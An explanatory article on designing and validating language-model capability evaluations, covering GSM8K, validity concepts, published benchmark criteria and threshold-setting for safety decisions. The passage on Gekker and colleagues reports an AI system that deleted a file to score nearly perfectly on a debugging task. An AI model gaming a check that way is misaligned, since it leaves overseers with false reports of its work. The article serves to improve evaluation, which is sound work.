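# Design criteria for evaluations of language model capabilities

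## What a capability evaluation consists of

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to text with text, and it can often operate other software too. To evaluate a model's capability, someone gives it tasks, scores the results and uses the scores to support a claim about what it can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that different people reuse to compare models. "Capability" means what a model can do with suitable instructions and tools and enough attempts, which may be more than it does by default.

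Developers run evaluations while building models, companies run them before adopting one, and governments increasingly rely on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the high-risk class have considerably more obligations, but the classification means little if the benchmark does not measure the risk.

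### Target, task, metric and claim

An evaluation has four parts: a target capability, a task that stands in for it, a metric that turns responses into a score, and a claim that somebody draws from the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this breakdown to review 445 benchmarks, calling the target capability a "phenomenon". Its worked example is GSM8K, which is old and easy by current standards but simple enough to show all four parts.

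*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's GSM8K. The target capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Human writers produced about 8,500 of these problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets (4 × 2 × 12 = 96, and 96 / 16 = 6). The metric is exact match. Each answer scores 1 if the model's final number matches the answer key and 0 if it does not, and the overall score is the average, so a model that gets 950 of the 1,000 test problems right scores 95%. The intermediate working is not scored, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through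 flawed reasoning.

The last component is the claim. Most problems start here, because one score can accompany claims of very different scope. "The model answered 95% of the GSM8K test items correctly" only reports what happened. "The model can solve grade-school word problems" also covers problems the model hasn't been given. "The model can reason mathematically" covers a great deal that GSM8K does not contain. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (February 2026), separates the two narrowest claims by distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

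Salaudeen and colleagues make the same point with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The wider the gap between what evaluators measured and what they assert, the more evidence they need. A benchmark is therefore valid or invalid only for a particular claim, and one that fails to support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths questions, but ask for greater clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

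### How a correct score can support a wrong conclusion

Evaluators can observe some things directly, such as a model's accuracy on the exercises in one textbook, but they have to infer mathematical reasoning from the model's responses. They do not all mean the same thing by that term. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) observes that MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, starts from problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research, though results on both are called mathematical reasoning.

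Capability is inferred from a model's responses, so a score can accurately record performance on the test items and still mislead. One cause is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for it by commissioning 1,205 new problems, written without language models, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to show larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models of that time showed little or no drop, though, and even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so the inflated GSM8K scores still reflected some real ability.

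Other causes have nothing to do with memory. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the main difficulty of GSM8K to both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, so a low score might reflect poor reading. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reports that scores fell when the experimenters changed the numbers in GSM8K problems, and fell significantly for every model tested when they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. These results describe models from 2024, not current ones, but evaluators can still use the method of changing something that should make no difference to a reasoner and checking whether the score changes.

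Scores can also come out too low. Zhang and colleagues found that their testing software's default limit of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cut some models off before they had finished their working, so the evaluation would have partly measured how briefly the models wrote. They raised the limit to 1,000.

Sometimes the answer key is at fault. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked older benchmarks by hand in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and estimated that 5% of GSM8K items were faulty, compared with an original estimate of below 2%. One problem begins with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". Leading models already scored about 95%, so the score alone could not show whether the missing 5% came from the models or the benchmark.

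### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. Language models usually involve some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. An average hides this. NIST gives the example of two task sets on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%: word problems about small tables, and questions about whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered each individual table question more consistently than each logic question, although the averages were about equal. (Vendrow and colleagues use "reliability" for something else, a model's ability to answer a category of clear questions correctly nearly every time. A model that makes the same mistake on every run gives a repeatable measurement and is unreliable in their sense.)

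Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the target capability. In measurement theory, a construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Reliability does not guarantee construct validity. For example, a model that has memorised the GSM8K answers will get the same high score every time, but that score will be poor evidence of reasoning.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. GSM8K problems are short, and nearly all of them contain the information needed to solve them. A shopkeeper's question about a muddled set of receipts is not so short or complete, and a model that solves GSM8K problems might fail to answer it.

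These ideas come from psychological testing, which has had the same problem for much longer. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the committee's main innovation, construct validity. It concerns attributes such as proneness to anxiety, for which there is no fully trustworthy measure to check a test against. Testers therefore have to gather several kinds of evidence, and evaluators of language models now look for the same kinds.

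Face validity is the weakest kind of validity. GSM8K has it if a schoolteacher who reads a page of the benchmark agrees that it looks like a test of multi-step arithmetic problems. Wallach and colleagues call this judgement inherently subjective, and a good measure can lack face validity. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an expanding column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. Content validity concerns coverage, so a benchmark of school mathematics with no geometry would lack it, however good the items. Some gaps in coverage are harder to see. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a contest exam that students sit without calculators. The exam writers therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on it would not predict how a model copes with large numbers.

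A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks will still use a block test if its scores predict job performance. GSM8K scores would have predictive validity for bookkeeping if models with higher scores later added up more invoices correctly.

The remaining two kinds are convergent evidence, which is agreement between measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of correlation with things the test should not measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that might measure either anxiety or academic ambition. It correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which is convergent evidence. It shows almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is discriminant evidence and makes ambition an unlikely explanation. For GSM8K,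 agreement with an independently written set of word problems would be convergent evidence. Wallach and colleagues cite a discriminant failure that Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022, when scores on mathematical tasks correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which should have no bearing on reasoning.

Bean and colleagues put all five kinds under construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep content validity and prediction separate from it. The classification matters less than Wallach and colleagues' point that evidence gathered in one context does not automatically carry over to another, so evaluators have to re-examine validity whenever they put a test to a new use.

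### Two neighbouring kinds of study

People often confuse capability evaluations with propensity evaluations and human uplift studies. *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes the three. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a capability evaluation can test whether a model can solve the cookie problem, while a propensity evaluation can measure how often it abandons the right answer when a user insists on a wrong one. A human uplift study measures how much a model improves a person's performance compared with what the person could do without it, for instance with an internet search.

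The difference between capability and uplift matters most for dangerous knowledge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a model's ability to supply information does not mean that the information was hard to find elsewhere, or that it changes what a malicious person can do. CSET cites a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, in which Mouton, Lucas and Guest found that participants' own expertise was more likely than access to a language model to affect their success at planning a biological attack. That result concerns the models available at the time, but it shows why a capability score alone cannot establish whether a model provides uplift. Uplift studies also have validity problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model's fluency or wordiness can raise participants' scores without improving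 their skill in the subject.

### Formats

In a multiple-choice evaluation, the model selects from listed answers. Scoring is easy and unambiguous, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and few real users supply the options. The model may not even have to write an answer. Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, describes a common method in which the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer. This method can credit a model that would have written something not on the list if asked to write its own answer.

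In an open-answer evaluation, the model writes its own answer. GSM8K answers are easy to grade because each item has one correct number. An essay or a medical explanation has no single string to match, so human graders or another language model score it using a written marking scheme. Tasks like these are closer to ordinary use, but grading them costs more and introduces the grader's errors.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a working environment, and score what it gets done over many steps. In one benchmark in Bean and colleagues' review, models carry out shopping requests from real people on a mock website. The result depends on the model and on the surrounding software, including the program that passes the model's commands to the tools and the restricted environment in which they run, so an evaluator who sees a failure has to find out which part caused it.

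### Three uses

Evaluators want a score for different reasons, and a design that suits one purpose can be poor for another.

Researchers building a model use evaluations to guide their work. They train many small variants, change one thing at a time and compare scores, so they need tests that are quick, cheap and sensitive to small improvements. For short early experiments, Open Evals recommends comparing the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers without showing it the options, because models early in training have not yet learned to handle lettered choices. The resulting score is useful during development but is weak evidence of how the model would serve a customer.

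Someone choosing a model for a job needs tasks that resemble the job, even if that means writing new ones, and cares more about typical performance than the best case. Standard benchmarks can help produce a shortlist. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents them as a way to inform procurement, particularly for organisations short of time or expertise, and acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

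People deciding whether a model is safe to release usually want to know the most it could do in the wrong hands. Missing a capability the model has is the worse mistake for them, so they put effort into elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and number of attempts to get the model's best performance. They also have to test for dangerous capabilities indirectly. To assess whether a model could help with a biological attack, for example, they use proxies such as its knowledge of laboratory protocols.

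The choice of prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A researcher comparing training methods uses the same prompt for every model, so that any difference in score comes from the training. A buyer uses the prompt that the finished product will use. A safety evaluator rewrites the prompt for each model until the score stops rising. All three could test the same model on the same problems and get different scores, and each score would be correct for the claim it is used to support.

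## The published quality standards and how existing benchmarks meet them

Several groups have published criteria for a good evaluation. They agree on the basics, such as stating what the test measures and keeping its answers out of training data. Some of their advice conflicts because they wrote for readers with different priorities, such as researchers who want colleagues to adopt a benchmark and officials deciding whether a model is safe to release.

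### Who wrote the lists, and for whom

*Successful language model evals*, by Jason Wei, gives the most informal list. The post is undated but was probably written around 2024, judging by its examples. Wei, who built two popular benchmarks, discusses what makes researchers adopt one. He counts an evaluation as successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. GSM8K easily meets this standard, because papers on getting models to reason step by step all used it.

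Wei thinks most unsuccessful evaluations have at least one of seven flaws. They have too few items (he recommends at least 1,000), contain many errors, are too complicated, take too much work to run, test something researchers don't care about, grade answers wrongly, or saturate too quickly, meaning leading models soon score too high for the benchmark to distinguish them. Errors in the answer key do more damage as models improve. Wei stopped using the Natural Questions benchmark once GPT-4 was good enough that, when it disagreed with the answer key, the key was more likely to be wrong.

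Wei drew on his own experience, while *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) drew on benchmarking practice in other fields, including transistor hardware and bioinformatics, and on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It lists 46 criteria, although an abstract of the paper on a Stanford website gives 40. Fourteen of the 46 concern design, for example whether the developers define the tested capability, involve experts in the subject and report how well humans and random guessing would do. The others cover implementation (for example, whether there is a script that reproduces the published results), documentation (whether the developers discuss the benchmark's limitations) and maintenance (whether users can report faults).

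Reuel and colleagues kept only criteria that benchmark developers control, that the authors and interviewees agreed on, and that an outsider can check, such as whether a benchmark lists a contact person. They left out construct validity because judging whether the questions measure the target capability takes an expert in the subject, and they described the resulting assessment as minimum quality assurance.

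Construct validity is the main concern of Bean and colleagues, who make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define the target capability.
2. Measure that capability and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
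8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures its target.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K. Its developers wrote the problems from scratch, so the fourth recommendation raises no difficulty. They also reported results over several runs with standard deviations, but did not analyse errors. Bean and colleagues would add a set of unpublished problems and a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps model developers find test files in their training data and remove them. If the aim is to test reasoning, they suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as "4 × 2 × 12 / 16" and having the scoring program calculate the result, so that arithmetic mistakes don't affect the score. They accept that practical trade-offs will sometimes keep a benchmark from satisfying every item, and ask developers to publish the completed checklist with a reason for each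 item they skipped.

Safety evaluators have more specific needs. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) addresses them, drawing on experience at Pattern Labs, an AI security company. It starts with the decision that the evaluation will inform and lists six desirable properties: a realistic risk scenario, absence from the training data, a clear level of difficulty, a clearly stated subject, "high signal density" and a scoring method that suits the decision. An evaluation with high signal density shows more than whether the model passed. For example, a model that carries out 90% of a cyberattack correctly but fails at the last step gets a pass/fail score of zero, even though a human attacker might have needed help with only the first 90%.

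Each property addresses a fault found in a real evaluation. In one case, an AI system was given a debugging task and scored on whether its output was identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced no output and got a nearly perfect score. Gekker and colleagues therefore want evaluators to identify every kind of output that would pass, to confirm that no route is easier than the intended one. In another case, a model doing a hacking exercise wrote a command and correctly predicted its result without running anything, evidently because the exercise was in its training data.

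Government bodies have mostly written for people who run evaluations that others designed. NIST released a draft on automated benchmarks on 30 January 2026, based on its work with American AI companies and its own measurement research. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices in it preliminary. Researchers at Princeton objected that accuracy is necessary but insufficient as an objective, and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. As of early December 2026, NIST appears not to have published a final version. It has also started on uplift studies, with a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February.

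The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on NIST's January draft in its own guide. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a July post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guide as the network's first best-practice document. The guide is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated evaluations. It does not cover building new ones or interpreting results, so most of its advice on quality is about choosing benchmarks. It advises evaluators to write down what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, check that claim against how its developers built and validated it, read some of the items, and consider difficulty, contamination and cost.

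The European Union has connected its criteria to a law, the AI Act. The network's guide notes that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), in Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from what the evaluator thinks it comes from, and not from a flaw such as an output limit that cuts off the model's working. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act, and the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The requirement therefore applies only to those providers that choose to comply through the Code.

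### Where the criteria overlap and where they conflict

The table compares the five most detailed lists. "In part" means that a list includes the criterion as optional advice or covers only some of it.

| Criterion | Wei | Reuel and colleagues | Bean and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined target | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Components measured separately | Prefers one number | – | Yes | In part | Yes |
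| Realistic tasks or conditions | In part | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against contamination | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enough items, or stated uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Checked items and grading | Yes | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Suitable difficulty | Yes | In part | – | Yes | Yes |
| Study of errors or solution methods | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
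| Ease of running | Yes | Yes | – | In part | Yes |
| Upkeep after release | – | Yes | – | In part | In part |

A "yes" in every column of a row is weaker support for that criterion than it looks, because the lists have influenced one another. The network's advice on defining a target repeats items from Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. Bean and colleagues cite *BetterBench*, Gekker and colleagues cite Wei, and Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the working groups for the EU Code. The overlap is therefore better evidence of a shared convention than of five groups independently reaching the same conclusion.

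Ease of use often conflicts with realism. Wei calls BIG-Bench, a very large collection of tasks, one of his favourite evaluations, but thinks it never became widely used because it was so laborious to run, with too many subsets and two different kinds of testing software. Gekker and colleagues would accept more labour for a realistic task, and prefer capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system, to riddles about security. The network adds that once evaluators decide to automate the grading, they tend to drift towards testing whatever a machine can score easily, even if they wanted to know something else. A quick test is sensible for a researcher comparing fifty versions of a model, but a decision about release justifies more effort because that is where a wrong answer does the most harm.

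Wei also thinks a benchmark needs a single headline number, whereas Bean and colleagues and the network want evaluators to measure the components of a capability separately. Suppose a benchmark of "agentic capabilities" combines understanding what the user wants with producing correctly formatted commands. Two models could both score 70%, one because it misreads requests and the other because it makes formatting errors. Their developers would need to fix different things. Developers can publish the component scores as well as the total, but someone still has to choose how much weight each component gets. Bean and colleagues accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

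Another conflict concerns openness. Reuel and colleagues give credit for publishing the test data and code, because others can then check the results. The network points out that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. Wei finds hidden tests inconvenient and passes on a compromise from the computer scientist Chris Manning. Manning suggests having both a public and a private set and watching for models that score very differently on the two. This keeps most of the convenience of a public test, but outsiders have to trust whoever maintains the private set.

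Gekker and colleagues find that the criteria on their list can conflict, as in a test of whether a model can discover security flaws. If the model has internet access, it can look up a published flaw, and the test no longer measures discovery. If the evaluators cut off access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, since attackers can go online. Which problem is worse depends on whether the evaluators are worried about new flaws or about the exploitation of known ones, so they have to decide that before the list is useful.

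### How 24 well-known benchmarks scored

Reuel and colleagues applied their criteria to 24 benchmarks in 2024. Sixteen were for foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), and eight were for other kinds of AI. They gave priority to benchmarks in common use rather than sampling at random. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark independently and then agreed on a score for every criterion: 15 for meeting it fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 for neither meeting nor mentioning it. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

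The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation. Those for foundation models averaged 5.5 on implementation, compared with 7.5 for the others. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and another four had scripts for only some of the results. Without a full set of scripts, a user who gets a score that differs from the published one cannot easily tell whether the model, the settings or the benchmark is responsible.

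The audit also found that 14 of the 24 benchmarks neither ran the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. Suppose one model scores 81%, 84% and 86% on three runs of a benchmark, and a second model scores 85% on its only run. These scores are almost no evidence of which model is better, but a reader who sees only 81% and 85% will probably think the second one is.

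MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, came last with a weighted average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got 11.0. Developers were reporting both when they announced new models, without mentioning any difference in quality. Wei ranks the two nearly in reverse, listing MMLU among the great successes because almost every paper used it and calling GPQA a good evaluation that is hard to use because its scores fluctuate with the prompt.

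The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different things. Reuel and colleagues define only one weighted average, which combines implementation, documentation and maintenance and leaves out design. MMLU's low score is therefore mainly a criticism of its developers' work in those three areas. The score shows little about whether MMLU's questions are a good test of knowledge, and the benchmark's popularity does not show this either.

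Equal weighting causes a similar problem. *BetterBench* gives comments in the code the same weight as a definition of the target. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is reasonable for a minimum standard, but a buyer should look at the individual criteria before preferring a benchmark that scores 11 to one that scores 9. Stanford FSI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, a policy brief based on the audit, urges policymakers to encourage anyone who relies on a benchmark to state its quality, and an average alone would be a poor way to do so.

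### How 445 benchmark papers described their own validity

Bean and colleagues covered far more benchmarks and asked more about what their scores mean than about how they are packaged. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out off-topic papers, which left 522, and human reviewers cut those to 445. Twenty-nine experts read the final set and answered a fixed list of questions about each paper's target capability, tasks, metrics and claims.

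Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were for contested terms, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Defining a contested term is still useful because readers know which meaning the developers chose, but two benchmarks that share a label may measure different things.

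Breaking a capability into parts matters for most of these benchmarks, because 61.2% defined their target as a combination of several abilities. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary English, while 28.5% relied entirely on artificial tasks. In 42.6% of the benchmarks, at least some items came from an existing benchmark. Reusing items carries over any faults in the original and makes it more likely that models were already trained on them.

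The papers did worst on statistics. Only 16.0% of them, about 71 of 445, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This agrees with what Reuel and colleagues found, although their sample was much smaller and their question slightly different. Fixing the problem usually takes only a few more runs of the model and a standard calculation. NIST tried a more elaborate method on 22 models and three benchmarks and reports that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

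Bean and colleagues report that 53.4% of papers presented evidence of construct validity, but they counted fairly modest things as evidence, including a developer's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Elsewhere they say the same papers discussed or justified their validity, which is a more accurate description. Firmer kinds of support were less common. About 35% of the papers compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 32% compared models with humans, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

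All these percentages depend on the judgement of the reviewers, and the reviewers did not always agree. Two people coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement, averaged over 30 questions, was .524 on a scale called the Brennan–Prediger kappa. The scale corrects for lucky agreement. Zero is the agreement one would expect if both people picked their answers at random, and 1 is perfect agreement. If p is the share of cases in which they agree and k is the number of possible answers, then

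kappa = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A kappa of .524 means that the two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time on a yes/no question and about 64% of the time on a question with four possible answers. Most of the 445 papers had only one primary reviewer, so a different team could easily have got 73% or 83% where Bean and colleagues got 78.2%, and the decimals mean very little. The broad pattern is more reliable, because it would take a great many mistakes, nearly all in the same direction, to turn 16% into a majority.

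If experts answering the same questions often disagree about whether a paper defines its target clearly or supports its claims, developers who judge their own benchmarks on those points can easily be too generous. They have much less leeway with criteria such as "reports a standard error". The criteria that matter most for validity are probably also the hardest to apply consistently, which may be why Reuel and colleagues kept to things that an outsider could verify.

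Bean and colleagues describe other limits of the review. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, some of which have been very influential. The screening model had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions) of 84% on a trial of 50 papers, so it probably excluded some papers that belonged in the review. The review includes no papers from after 2024, so its figures cannot show whether practice has improved since the checklists came out.

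### Whether meeting the criteria makes an evaluation better

Nobody seems to have shown that evaluations that meet more of these criteria better predict what models do elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge this and say that validating their guidelines experimentally would be valuable future work. Reuel and colleagues validated their assessment by showing it to people from the groups they had interviewed and revising it in response. Bean and colleagues derived their recommendations from the review and refined them over five meetings. These are sensible ways to write a checklist, but they can only show that informed people find it reasonable, which is close to face validity.

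*BetterBench* found that benchmarks with higher design scores also tended to have higher usability scores, with a correlation of 0.69. But the same reviewers gave both scores using the same assessment, so the correlation may only mean that careful developers are careful about everything. A better test of whether the checklist identifies good benchmarks would compare its scores with something outside it. For example, researchers could measure how well each of 50 coding benchmarks predicts which models do best on new programming work, then check whether the benchmarks with higher checklist scores predict better.

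Some individual criteria have experimental support. Tests on the newly written GSM8K-style problems described earlier showed that contamination can inflate a score by several points, and manual rechecking of answer keys found errors that artificially lowered the maximum score. Checking for contamination and faulty answers should therefore make a score more accurate. Criteria such as consulting domain experts or describing typical users are plausible but have much less evidence to support them.

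Another way to test a set of criteria is to see whether it rejects bad benchmarks. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, did this at Meta, where an AI agent builds coding benchmarks from changes programmers have made to the company's software. The agent runs models of known relative strength on each candidate benchmark and repairs the benchmark until it passes a set of automatic quality checks. The researchers ran these checks on a deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken graders, and the checks rejected all six. In simulations where the researchers shuffled the models' names, so that there was no true ranking to find, random versions of a candidate benchmark passed at most 1.4% of the time.

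None of the lists above has been tested this way, though a test would be fairly easy to arrange. Someone could take a sound benchmark, corrupt a tenth of its answers or replace its items with irrelevant ones, and see whether reviewers using the checklist notice. A benchmark that passes the checks may still be invalid, and Shahidi and colleagues call their own checks necessary but not sufficient. Checks that rely on a known ranking of models may also reject a benchmark that correctly measures something the weaker model does better.

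Even a benchmark with a clear definition and good statistics can disagree with another that claims to measure the same thing. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines this for tests of harmful behaviour, which are not capability evaluations but have the same problem. If two benchmarks both measure fraud, for example, their rankings of models on fraud should resemble each other more than one benchmark's fraud ranking resembles its own ranking on another harm. In some categories, however, a model's rank depended more on the benchmark than on the harm being tested. The analysis is exploratory, partly because categories with the same name may contain different kinds of prompts. But it shows that benchmarks could agree well overall while disagreeing about a particular category, which a reviewer checking either benchmark against a checklist could not have detected.

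## Choosing which capability to measure

Whether a capability is worth measuring depends on what somebody will do with the result, so it makes sense to identify the decision first and then design a test to inform it. Otherwise, even a benchmark with a clear target and careful statistics may measure something nobody needed to know. Starting from the decision matters most in safety evaluation. If evaluators miss a dangerous capability, a developer may release a model it should have held back. If they are too strict, people lose the benefits of a harmless model, and Gekker and colleagues warn that decision makers may have stopped trusting the evaluation by the time a real risk appears.

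### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues derive the test from the decision in four steps. They illustrate the steps with an imaginary official who must decide whether to allow an AI system's release and worries that it could help software developers with no security background attack critical infrastructure.

The official must first decide who will use the result and how. If reaching a fixed score automatically blocks the release, the result must be conclusive by itself. If experts read the results first, they can also learn from partial successes and strange failures. In the example, experts analyse the results before the decision, and the official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction.

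The next step is to identify the threats. A threat model describes who might cause which harm with a model's help, and how. A risk scenario is a specific case of a threat model, with details such as the kind of target and the time frame. For example, "amateurs build powerful attack tools" is a threat model, while "a talented developer quickly writes ransomware with a model's help and sells it to several criminals" is a scenario. The official's earlier answers rule out some scenarios, since a jurisdiction without nuclear plants doesn't need a scenario about them. The example also assumes the official is worried only about insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators. Nobody can list every threat in advance, so the advice is to start with the main ones and refine the list as the evaluations develop.

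The third step is to work out which capabilities matter most. An attack usually takes several abilities, and evaluators would waste effort by testing the ones that the attacker already has. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, by Pattern Labs (now Irregular), recommends looking for measurable skills that would make a critical difference to someone trying to cause harm. Such a skill is usually a bottleneck for much of the attacker's work, the hardest part of the work, or something that lets the harm grow to a much larger scale. In telephone fraud against people in another country, for example, speaking their language would be a bottleneck, winning a suspicious person's trust might be the hardest part, and holding a thousand conversations at once would provide the scale. Evaluators would not need to test the ability to write down a stolen card number, because it meets none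 of these criteria.

In the official's case, the insiders can already program and already know their employer's systems, so a model that is good at either adds little. They also don't need help researching the target from outside. They lack the ability to get from one computer to the rest of the organisation's network without losing control, and Gekker and colleagues choose that as the target capability. An evaluator who had started from the word "cybersecurity" could easily have picked a general hacking test that mostly measured skills irrelevant to this decision.

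The last step is to set a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous enough to change the decision. Evaluators can work back from an amount of harm they consider unacceptable, or compare the model with what attackers can already do without it. The threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and strongly connected to the threat, and experts should be able to agree from the results on whether the model has crossed it. In the example, an attack that ordinary security software would stop does no harm, so the threshold is that the model's code spreads through a network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. Evaluators can test this against the kind of protection that infrastructure operators must have. They also need some tests just below the threshold, to see whether a model is getting close.

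Gekker and colleagues consider the condition about agreement crucial, and want experts to debate their disagreements while designing the evaluation. If a threshold is "high-school level", its meaning is much easier to discuss before the results arrive than afterwards, when everyone knows which answer would permit the release. They also prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, because the link between capability and risk is complicated and somebody should work it out beforehand.

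Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found this hard in practice. Its safety policy has tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds since 2023, but Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high either. The company then supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

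The convenience and relevance conditions conflict here. A quick quiz is convenient but only loosely related to the threat, while a laboratory trial is closely related but very inconvenient. If no available test is good enough on both counts, experts may still disagree about the result, however carefully the threshold is worded, so evaluators should also decide in advance what happens if the result is unclear.

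### Four tests for an evaluation idea

Many evaluations begin with an idea for a test, and their designers choose which capability it should measure only later, if at all. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) gives four criteria for judging such ideas. He says he is raising concerns rather than stating confident conclusions, but that he often sees proposals that fail all four.

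Ngo's first criterion is that evaluators can measure their chosen target with scientific rigour. They can study some capabilities in a laboratory, but a model's effect on the economy or on science depends on how people use it and on the society around it, so tests of the model alone will often predict that effect badly. Rigour also means making it obvious that the evaluators couldn't have designed the test to get the answer they wanted. Ngo wants evaluations to be as simple as possible because each arbitrary choice is another opportunity for p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the preferred result).

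The second criterion is a signal across scales. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, has only two outcomes, so it is informative only for the short period when machines are close to passing. Ngo would much rather have a measure that keeps showing improvement over several orders of magnitude, so that people can extrapolate from it. Such a measure can still have a threshold, as long as the threshold is a point on a longer scale. An official who learns only that a model failed to reach 10% doesn't know whether the next model is likely to reach it.

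Third, the capability should be clearly worrying. Hacking and deception already concern a lot of people, so a high score needs little explanation.

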